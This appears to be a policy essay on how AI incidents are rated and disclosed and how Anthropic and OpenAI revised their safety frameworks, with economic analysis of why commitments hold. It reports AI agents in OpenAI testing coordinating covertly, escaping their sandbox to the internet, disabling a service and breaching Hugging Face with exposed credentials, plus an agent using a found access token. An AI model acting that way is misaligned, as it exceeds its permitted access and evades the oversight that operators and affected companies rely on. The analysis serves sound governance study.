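Most companies rate incidents on an internal scale. Cruise, for example, raised its robotaxi crash from Sev-1 to Sev-0. Outsiders seldom see the criteria for each level. OpenAI's incident response plan includes events that the company isn't legally required to report, and the company has a separate plan for cybersecurity. Staff decide whether an event qualifies as an incident, rate its severity, and then check whether the company has to report it.

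The months before the intrusion show why the levels matter. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

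OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Each event looked minor and nobody outside the company had yet been hurt, so it's easy to judge the company too harshly for this. It is more useful to criticise how the company shared information. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen such messages six weeks earlier. A scale that rates each event separately would also have missed the pattern, unless it had a rule that raises the severity when agents break the same restriction again.

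OpenAI said in August that it was developing severity-based triggers, which would define the behaviours that staff must escalate and the response at each level. These behaviours include attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI also planned separate thresholds for misbehaviour during training that requires immediate containment, a fix during the training run, or a fix before the next run.

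One of the new rules is already quite specific about when to pause an activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI gives the violation of a critical security boundary as an example. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the responders needed a reason to stop the test. If the alert had ranked among the most severe, they would have been expected under this rule to pause the test unless they could conclusively show in that time that the alert was false.

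OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but it is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would work in the next incident, because OpenAI used the hindsight of its investigation to make the monitor better at catching this type of behaviour (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

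### Deciding what to disclose

How a company classifies an event can matter more than the event's severity. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident and disclosed it a day after making the connection. It treated the wiki posts as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and said nothing publicly until outside researchers published a report in September. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

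The events differ because only the intrusion compromised another company's security. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web notes that OpenAI had signed such a standard, the EU Code, but accepts that the wiki posts do not fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with reports on six more cases. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other companies, take longer.

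These tracks sort cases by how much investigation they need, so a case's track reveals little about its severity. A trivial case and an alarming one could both be "ready for disclosure", while the worst cases may take the longest because they are likely to involve other companies. OpenAI can issue a notice before it finishes investigating, which would help with such delays. It says it favours disclosure when a case's significance is uncertain, and wants to develop more objective criteria with regulators and other developers.

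At first, employees who disagreed with a decision not to disclose could appeal to senior leaders. By November, these disagreements went to the Safety Advisory Group instead, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's later account of its safeguards. This gives the decision to people whose main job is safety, though they still work for OpenAI.

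### How people described the intrusion

Without an agreed scale, each party described in its own terms how serious the intrusion was. OpenAI first called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In late August the company called the intrusion a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and by mid-September it described the intrusion as its most severe event of this kind to date.

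OpenAI's emphasis had changed by the time of the lawsuit. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a company spokesperson's objection that the state had singled OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's earlier description of the event as unprecedented, since an unprecedented event can also be a sign of a problem that others share. But it makes the event sound more ordinary, and OpenAI said it while defending itself in a legal dispute.

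Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, credited OpenAI's cooperation and said that no company could solve AI safety by working in secret. Many security experts told reporters that basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents, which is a judgement about blame more than severity. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, accused OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public".

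Whether the incident affected customer data depends on whose customers are counted. OpenAI said the intrusion had no effect on its own customers' data, while Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets. Both statements can be true, but Xinhua shortened OpenAI's statement to say that the incident "did not affect customer data", and a reader who saw only that sentence would think nobody's data had been touched.

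For the Fukushima accident, outsiders could check the regulator's changing ratings against a written test and a published estimate. They can't check "unprecedented" or "warning shot" this way, because there is no test for either phrase. "Most severe to date" is slightly better because it ranks the event against others, but the ranking depends on which other incidents OpenAI has found.

### What incident databases can show

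Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors review the submissions. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and classify news stories. Both are useful for showing that a kind of failure has happened and for finding patterns. At PocketOS, the agent used an access token it found on a user's machine. At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that people had left exposed online, and in one of OpenAI's six September cases, a model searched public code for keys. These three cases are enough to suggest that developers should restrict agents' use of credentials they find.

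Databases are much worse at measuring how often incidents happen. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, a complete archive of public reports would have contained at most about a third of them. It is also unclear what counted as an incident, since EconoTimes describes the same incidents as agents escaping their testing environments, which is narrower than losing control.

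A change in disclosure can hide a change in the number of incidents. Suppose a company has 80 incidents one year and discloses 27. The next year it has 40 and discloses them all. A database of disclosed incidents would show a 48 percent increase, although the actual number had halved. OpenAI's new reporting framework could have this effect, so a rise in the company's published cases would not by itself show that its models were behaving worse.

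Dates cause a similar problem. Some of the behaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 dated from October 2025. A chart by publication date would show six incidents on one day, while a chart by occurrence date would spread them over most of a year and keep changing as the company disclosed older cases.

The unit to count is also unclear. The complaint describes about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. A database would probably list this as one incident, but someone could instead count each agent, server or affected company. Most entries also have no denominator, so 80 incidents could be a high rate or a very low one.

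Severity ratings in these databases can also be misleading, just as the OECD's entry on PocketOS was misleading about the lost data. Dramatic events are more likely to reach the news, so the average recorded incident is probably more severe than the average incident overall. Editors can correct a rating when they get better information, but they can't correct for minor incidents that nobody reported.

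Mandatory reporting would fix some of this, as it has for driverless cars, but only if the definition of a reportable incident is broad enough. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents reported to it. Unless developers read the deception test broadly, the summary could omit intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, even if several happened that year.

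## How often the definitions are revised, and in which direction

A company judges a model or an incident by the version of its definitions in force at the time, and some versions last only a few weeks. Anthropic's record is easy to follow because its Responsible Scaling Policy ends with a changelog that dates every version and describes the changes. Anthropic revised the policy eight times in the 1,023 days between the first version (19 September 2023) and version 3.4 (8 July 2026). The first four revisions took 889 days and the next four took 134, so the average gap fell from 222 days to about 34. Version 3.4 lasted longer, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) was still quoting it as current policy in mid-November.

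Frequent revision isn't bad in itself, since readers can check a small, logged change more easily than a rewrite. Anthropic (2026) links to a marked-up comparison with the previous text for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which made larger changes. Whether the revisions made the policy stricter matters more than how often they happened.

### Coding Anthropic's changes

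One can classify a change by comparing what the old and new texts would require of the company, given the same model and the same facts. A change tightens the policy if the new text requires more, such as an earlier safeguard or a wider disclosure, and loosens it if the new text requires less. It merely clarifies the policy if the new text requires the same as any reasonable reading of the old one. A change is doubtful if it tightens some duties and loosens others, if its direction is unclear, or if it settles an ambiguity in the company's favour.

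This rule gives 28 changes when applied to the descriptions in Anthropic's changelog. The count excludes wording corrections and treats the version 3.0 rewrite as only two changes, one to what Anthropic must do and one to what it must report.

| Version | Tightened | Loosened | Clarified | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (15 October 2024) | New threshold for AI research; new reports on abilities and safeguards; more internal and outside scrutiny | Self-replication no longer triggers stronger safeguards by itself; full tests less often; fixed testing margins dropped; basic security standard narrowed; lighter safeguards for trusted users | Meaning of "ASL" | General argument for safety replaces preset tests; required outcomes replace lists of safeguards |
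| 2.1 (31 March 2025) | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Promise to define the next level's tests early dropped | AI research threshold split in two | |
| 2.2 (14 May 2025) | | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | | |
| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | Regular risk reports and published safety goals | Some safeguards now depend on what competitors do | | |
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | | | Freedom to pause at any time; use of staff feedback | AI research threshold reworded |
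| 3.2 (29 April 2026) | Oversight trust gains powers over outside review | | | |
| 3.3 (26 May 2026) | | | | Threshold for novel weapons reworded; updates between risk reports "refined" |
| 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Duty to disclose that a report has redactions | Fewer staff must see full risk reports; reports may run 30 days behind | | AI research threshold reworded again; outside reviewers may each see only part of a report |

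Ten changes loosened the policy and seven tightened it. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, ten or more of the 17 would have loosened it about 31 percent of the time, so the totals alone are no evidence of a tendency to loosen the policy.

The pattern is clearer when the changes are sorted by the part of the policy they altered.

| Part of the policy | Tightened | Loosened | Clarified | Doubtful |
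|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Response | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Procedure | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Anthropic has added thresholds and reports, but none of its four changes to the required response clearly made it stricter. Four is a small sample, and singling out this category after seeing the counts risks the same error as choosing a drug trial's main outcome after seeing the results. The table also counts a footnote the same as a promise to halt development. But the loosening of the response in version 3.0 was probably the most important of the 28 changes, so weighting the changes by importance would strengthen the pattern.

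### The doubtful cases

Only one change altered the level of harm. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel weapons required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, potential damage comparable to that of COVID-19 has been enough, which is stricter. But to meet the threshold, the model must now also be able to replace scarce experts, whereas significant help used to be enough. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes must be able to use the model to design, make and spread a weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom it would otherwise need.

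Neither wording is stricter for every model. A model that greatly speeds up such a specialist's work but cannot replace the specialist could reach only the old threshold. A model that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19, would reach only the new one.

Anthropic has rewritten the threshold for automated AI research more often than any other. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 and changed the wording in March 2025 and in February, April and July 2026. In April, Anthropic explained that version 3.0's test, compressing two years of AI progress into one, meant doubling the rate at which AI abilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. A model would probably double productivity first, because doubling productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications but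 conceded that this one was somewhat substantive.

The July revision ruled out another reading, which compared the pace of AI progress with what it would be without AI. If slower growth in computing power halved that pace and AI tools doubled it again, progress would be twice as fast as without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect acceleration. In both April and July, the company rejected the reading under which it would have crossed the threshold sooner.

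Anthropic could still meet the threshold after these rewordings. Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026 the company disclosed in papers for its share offering that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". That wording makes it unlikely that the company revised the definition only to avoid meeting it.

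Small differences in the definition can still decide the result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examines the August report, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

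In Anthropic's own illustration, normal progress multiplies a combined measure of computing power and efficiency by 9 in a year. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one:

9² = 81

A factor of 1.97 would give 9^1.97, or about 76. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to confidently tell 76 from 81, so whether the company had crossed the line in July depended mostly on judgement.

### OpenAI's April 2025 revision

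OpenAI released its first Preparedness Framework in late 2023, replaced it on 15 April 2025, and was still using the new version in September 2026. It has revised its framework much less often than Anthropic, but this one revision changed which dangers the framework covers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the changes.

The 2023 version tracked four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and a single category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It said it would handle the danger through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. These measures may work well, but none is a capability threshold that holds back a release. Persuasion probably failed the framework's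 new requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, since influence campaigns usually work gradually.

OpenAI also split up autonomy. It kept tracking AI self-improvement, but moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a new list of "research categories", along with nuclear and radiological weapons. These areas could pose a risk of severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI promised to work on threat models and tests for them. Under the coding rule, this loosened the framework for the areas that lost their thresholds. The list also included sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, and attempts to undermine safeguards. Neither had been a separate category before, so the change slightly tightened the framework for them.

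A fair criticism of this decision uses only what OpenAI believed in April 2025, since judging it by the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 would be outcome bias. OpenAI thought autonomy could lead to severe harm and needed better tests, yet it gave up the existing threshold before it had a replacement.

OpenAI cut the number of levels from four to two, dropping Low and Medium and keeping High and Critical. This is closer to a clarification, because the most important duties were already attached to the upper levels. But the public can no longer see a model's rating rise from Low to Medium as an early sign of danger.

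Another change allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Writing these conditions down in advance is much better than relaxing the rules without explanation. But if the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can easily be more protective, and the main limit is then its own estimate of how much risk the adjustment would add.

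The clearest tightening was OpenAI's new procedural requirement for a Safeguards Report, which explains how the protections for a dangerous model work and how the company has checked them. The Safety Advisory Group reviews it alongside the report on the model's abilities.

Thirteen months later, OpenAI brought back two of the demoted subjects, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in its Frontier Governance Framework. The Californian and European rules behind that document are a simpler explanation than a change of mind about these dangers, though that is also possible.

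### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights. Before May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from its scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones, meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government or under its pressure. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

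Anthropic called this a minor revision that amended a footnote. It gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers the standard addressed. For biological and chemical weapons, the company was worried about large numbers of people using a model without its protections. It thought a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the model, so excluding them made little difference to the risk. For automated AI research, the main concern was that an AI system would sabotage the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal it.

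The argument about research is convincing within its limits. The argument about weapons is weaker because a thief could publish the weights and give many people an unprotected model. Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak is more likely than theft, but it can fix a jailbreak once it finds out, whereas it can't recall copies of a published model. Theft could therefore contribute much of the risk even if it is less likely.

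Anthropic's stated reasons also did not include anything it had learned that spring. In October 2024 the company had already clarified which attackers the ASL-3 standard covered, and it had issued version 2.1 only 44 days before version 2.2. It could have given the same reasons on either occasion. The approaching release almost certainly prompted the change. Opus 4 was released 611 days after the policy was first published, and a date chosen at random from that period would have had little more than a 1 percent chance of falling in the last eight days.

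That does not settle whether the change was a retreat. Engineers often discover that a requirement is pointless only when they have to meet it, which is also when they discover that it is expensive. Either discovery would have led Anthropic to revise the standard in the same week.

### The July 2026 review

In July 2026, the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that the leading companies among the nine it reviewed had weakened their commitments. WBUR covered the review in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered.

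| Company | Overall grade | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D | C− |
| xAI | F | D | D |

The other four were Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, and none of them got more than a D− overall.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers described this as moving the goalposts and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse its version 3.0 change to its pause commitments, and that Google DeepMind reverse its "backsliding".

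The grades do not measure that weakening, because reviewers marked each company against an absolute standard. A company that weakened a strong policy could still score higher than one that never had a policy. Anthropic's overall grade stayed the same although it had loosened its pause commitment, and Meta's grade rose. The institute also credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models it uses only internally. But a framework can cover more dangers while the company promises to do less about them, as happened at Anthropic.

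Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk from AI, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights openly. Each reviewer also chose how to weigh the evidence, and the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the panel disagreed. These are good reasons not to read much into the difference between a C and a C+. They weaken the finding about pause pledges less, because anyone can compare the old and new texts, and Anthropic's own changelog supports the finding in its case.

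### Telling learning from retreat

Companies have a strong defence for revising their thresholds, because the early ones were partly guesses. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought this ability, at the level it had first considered, justified ASL-3. Keeping a threshold that a company believes is wrong would waste effort and might draw attention away from a worse danger.

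The direction in which a company revises its thresholds is weak evidence of its motives, so it helps to look at how it made each change. Honest early guesses might prove too loose about as often as too strict, but a careful company may set its first limits too strictly on purpose, and then most of what it learns will lead it to loosen them.

The simplest thing to check is how much notice outsiders get before a revision takes effect. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, which can mean no notice. NHTSA published its 2025 changes to crash reporting more than seven weeks before they took effect. A few weeks' notice would let outsiders object before a company judges a model by the new wording.

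A company's stated reasons for changing a rule are more informative if they include something it did not know when it wrote the rule. Anthropic's changes of October 2024 partly meet this standard. It disclosed that it had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It explained that frequent deadlines had made teams rush tests they could have been improving. This was a real lesson from a year's experience, but it was also convenient, because it justified relaxing a deadline the company had just missed.

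The same review found that Anthropic had not designed some tests to show the required safety margin, which was meant to ensure that a model with six times the effective computing power would still lack the dangerous ability. Anthropic replaced this requirement with informal estimates because nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence. This is a better case of learning, since the problem was scientific and more effort by the company would not have solved it. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing its failures, because outsiders would otherwise have seen only the new rules.

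The timing of revisions needs the most careful interpretation. OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models the day after it published its new framework in April 2025, and Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold a week before the assessment date in its August risk report. Neither coincidence proves much, because a company that releases a model every two months and revises its definitions at random times would make about one revision in eight within the week before a release. Anthropic's May 2025 change is more suspicious because it altered a standard the company was about to apply for the first time.

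| Revision | Reason given | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion and autonomy | New criteria for choosing risks, and general lessons from testing and outside experts | New models the next day |
| Anthropic, May 2025: insiders | A specific argument about who could cause harm, with no new evidence | First model under the standard, eight days later |
| Anthropic, July 2026: AI research threshold | A specific ambiguity that had come up in discussion | Assessment date for the next risk report, seven days later |

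A company that has to change a rule just before using it can remove most of the suspicion by assessing the pending model under both versions and publishing both results. Anthropic could have done this in May 2025 by stating whether the security around Claude Opus 4 also met the earlier standard for insiders. Customers and regulators would then have known whether the release depended on the new footnote, and could have judged Anthropic's argument about theft with that in mind.

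## Why commitments give way and what makes them hold

A rule can be the best one for a company to announce but no longer the best one to follow when it applies. Economists call such a rule time-inconsistent. The company may want to abandon it even if it has learned nothing new since writing it.

### Promises that are best to make but not to keep

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account of why commitments give way in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants to stop people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will prefer building dams to letting the houses flood. So they build on the plain, and the government pays for the dams. The government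 makes the best choice at each moment but ends up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that losing the power to choose can be an advantage. One of his examples is the legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because others would have little reason to rely on its promises.

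The philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is named after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The plan worked because the sailors had wax in their ears and orders to ignore him. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more doubtful that constitutions work this way, partly because a society has nobody outside it to enforce the rule. A company that can amend its own safety framework overnight has the same problem.

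### When a company keeps a promise to wait

Suppose a developer promises customers that it will not release a new agent until the safeguards pass a set test (all the figures are invented). On the planned release date, the safeguards need another three months. Keeping the promise is the cheaper choice if

p × F > C

where C is the cost of the delay, F is what the company would lose if someone proved that it had broken the promise, and p is the chance that someone does.

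| | No rival release | After a rival's release |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay (C) | $60 million | $110 million |
| Chance of proof (p) | 30% | 30% |
| Loss if proved (F) | $250 million | $150 million |
| Expected penalty (p × F) | $75 million | $45 million |
| Cheaper choice | Wait | Release |

The rival's release gives the company more reason to break its promise. The company now loses more business by waiting, because customers can get a similar agent elsewhere, and less by breaking the promise, because customers who find out have only a less careful supplier to switch to. Harm that the agent might do to other people does not enter this calculation unless the company would have to pay for it.

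The company would do better if it could not break the promise. Suppose customers would pay $120 million more for an agent that is certain to meet the test, and there is a 50% chance that a rival will release. A company that has to wait in either case gains $120 million and expects to lose $85 million from delay, which leaves $35 million. If customers know the company will wait only half the time, they might pay only $60 million more. The company then expects to lose $52.5 million, the average of a $60 million loss from delay and a $45 million penalty, which leaves $7.5 million.

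Better detection can keep a company to its promise as effectively as larger penalties. If an outside auditor were certain to discover a broken promise, the expected penalty after the rival's release would be $150 million, and the company would wait. With only a 30 percent chance of proof, the penalty would have to exceed about $367 million for the company to wait.

Real companies also have motives other than money. Staff may refuse to release something they think is dangerous, and founders may care about keeping their word. But customers can't observe how strong these motives are, and the motives may weaken when a competitor is ahead.

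### Escape clauses

Several developers' safety frameworks include escape clauses, which let a company relax a promise in stated circumstances, in this case a rival's release. The usual argument for such a clause is that if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model with weak protections, one more model adds little danger. The risk that a model adds to what already exists is called marginal risk.

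OpenAI's April 2025 clause lets the company lower its requirements if another developer creates or releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the risk, and share information showing that the company is still more protective than the other developer.

Fortune (2025) noted how far this was from OpenAI's previous commitment not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". OpenAI's announcement of the clause mentioned only a rival's "high-risk system", but the clause also covers the Critical level.

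Another passage in the framework may matter more in practice. Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence of how well other developers protect their models. A competitor's weak safeguards can therefore influence an ordinary release decision, and this passage does not require OpenAI to announce it when that happens.

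*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how Anthropic's clause widened from a very narrow one. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. The second version, from October 2024, required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

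Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, although many people believed its promise to pause was binding and the company did not correct them. The clause that made the commitments conditional was in a footnote. In version 3.0, Anthropic made the dependence on competitors much more prominent. It used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them, but now it starts with weaker ones and promises to add more if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

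Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 contains a vaguer provision. The company recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one developer adopts them. It also said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The provision does not specify an event that would release the company from its promise, so an outsider could hardly tell whether the company had used the exception.

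### When an exception makes a rule more credible

Economists have found that a well-defined escape clause can make a rule more believable. In the invented example, the developer could promise to wait unless a rival has already released a similar agent. Customers might still pay only $60 million, since they get the protection half the time. But the developer now expects to lose only $30 million, because it delays half the time and never breaks its word. It keeps $30 million, compared with $7.5 million from a promise that everyone expects it to break.

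The gold standard, under which governments promised to exchange their currency for a fixed weight of gold, is the historical model. Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland argued in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995) that this promise had an implicit exception for major wars. Britain stopped exchanging notes for gold in 1797, during its wars with France, and resumed at the old rate in 1821. Investors could see the war, knew the government had not started it to escape its debts, and expected the exchange of notes for gold to resume afterwards.

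Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) adds the further condition that overriding a commitment must carry a penalty. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who is stricter about inflation than it is, and incurs a penalty if it overrules the banker. It therefore does so only after extreme shocks. Without the penalty, the government would overrule the banker all the time and the appointment would have no effect.

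OpenAI's clause meets some of these conditions. Anyone can see that a competitor has released a model, and OpenAI has to announce any adjustment, which hurts its reputation somewhat. But outsiders can't easily check whether the competitor's safeguards are comparable, since companies keep many details secret, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself. The clause also has no rule for restoring the original safeguards if the competitor improves.

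Anthropic's second version was harder to check because a forecast could trigger it. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Maurice Obstfeld showed in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1997) how an exception can help cause the emergency it is meant for. If investors expect a government to devalue its currency, they demand higher interest rates, which make devaluing more attractive. Similarly, two AI developers that each expect the other to cross a threshold without safeguards could both relax their commitments, even if neither would have relaxed them first.

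Williams and Freund also point out that a company that wants to use such a clause has an incentive to argue that its model adds little risk, even when this is untrue. To address this, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any risk report that relies partly on marginal risk. This makes the exception harder to use, as Lohmann's model implies it should be, but both bodies are still part of Anthropic's own governance.

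A credible rule can still be unsafe. The exception in the invented example suits the company and gives customers what they paid for, but it removes the delay whenever two developers have dangerous agents ready.

### How well companies kept their voluntary promises

The commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 carried no penalties, so they are a reasonable test of what reputation achieves by itself. Seven companies signed eight commitments that July, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in 2024.

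*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on that measure, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

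A zero in this audit means that a company published no evidence, not that it did nothing. Secrecy is easier to defend for security than for most subjects, because a detailed description of security measures might help an attacker. But a company could let an auditor inspect its security and publish only the conclusion. Without some check like this, customers can't tell whether a company quietly kept its promise or forgot about it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

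The Seoul commitments of 2024 included a duty that is much easier to audit, because a company either published a safety framework or did not. By METR's count, only 12 of the 20 signatories had done so by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. That count includes frameworks that SaferAI scored very poorly.

Elon Musk's xAI shows that a company can miss a deadline with little consequence. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, in time for the summit in France, and promised a revised version within three months. In May, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, pointed out that the deadline had passed. xAI did not publish the final version until August.

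Some disputes over whether a company kept a commitment depend on how its terms are defined. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published the model's safety document weeks later. Google had called the March version experimental and said it was keeping its commitments. A promise to publish information at release needs to define "release", because otherwise the company can choose a definition afterwards.

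### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53 turned part of this into a legal duty on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must cover the developer's thresholds, its safeguards and how it decides when to update the framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and must not make materially false or misleading statements about complying with it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

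The law does more to make developers follow their frameworks than to keep those frameworks strong. A developer that makes a "material modification" has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, the law does not define "material modification". It also sets no standard for a good justification, so a company could comply by explaining that a safeguard had become too expensive. Because a developer can publish up to 30 days after the change, it could apply a weaker rule to a new model before the public knows that the rule exists. Kydland and Prescott, by contrast, suggested that new economic policy rules take effect only after a two-year delay. Two years would be far too long for AI, but even a month's notice would make it harder to rewrite a rule to suit one release.

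Penalties depend on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. In the invented example, with a 30 percent chance of proof, such a fine would add at most $300,000 to an expected penalty that is $65 million too small. New York's RAISE Act has similar limits. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they were, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

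The laws may do more by making violations more likely to be proved. California protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the authorities, and lets courts award legal fees to those who win a suit over retaliation. Large developers also have to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that New York gives its financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules. A regulator with such powers could define a term like "material modification" without waiting for new legislation.

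*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the reasoning behind California's approach. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, then checks what they claim. The approach has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It depends heavily on the checks, because a company that writes its own rules and judges its own compliance is in much the same position as before the law.

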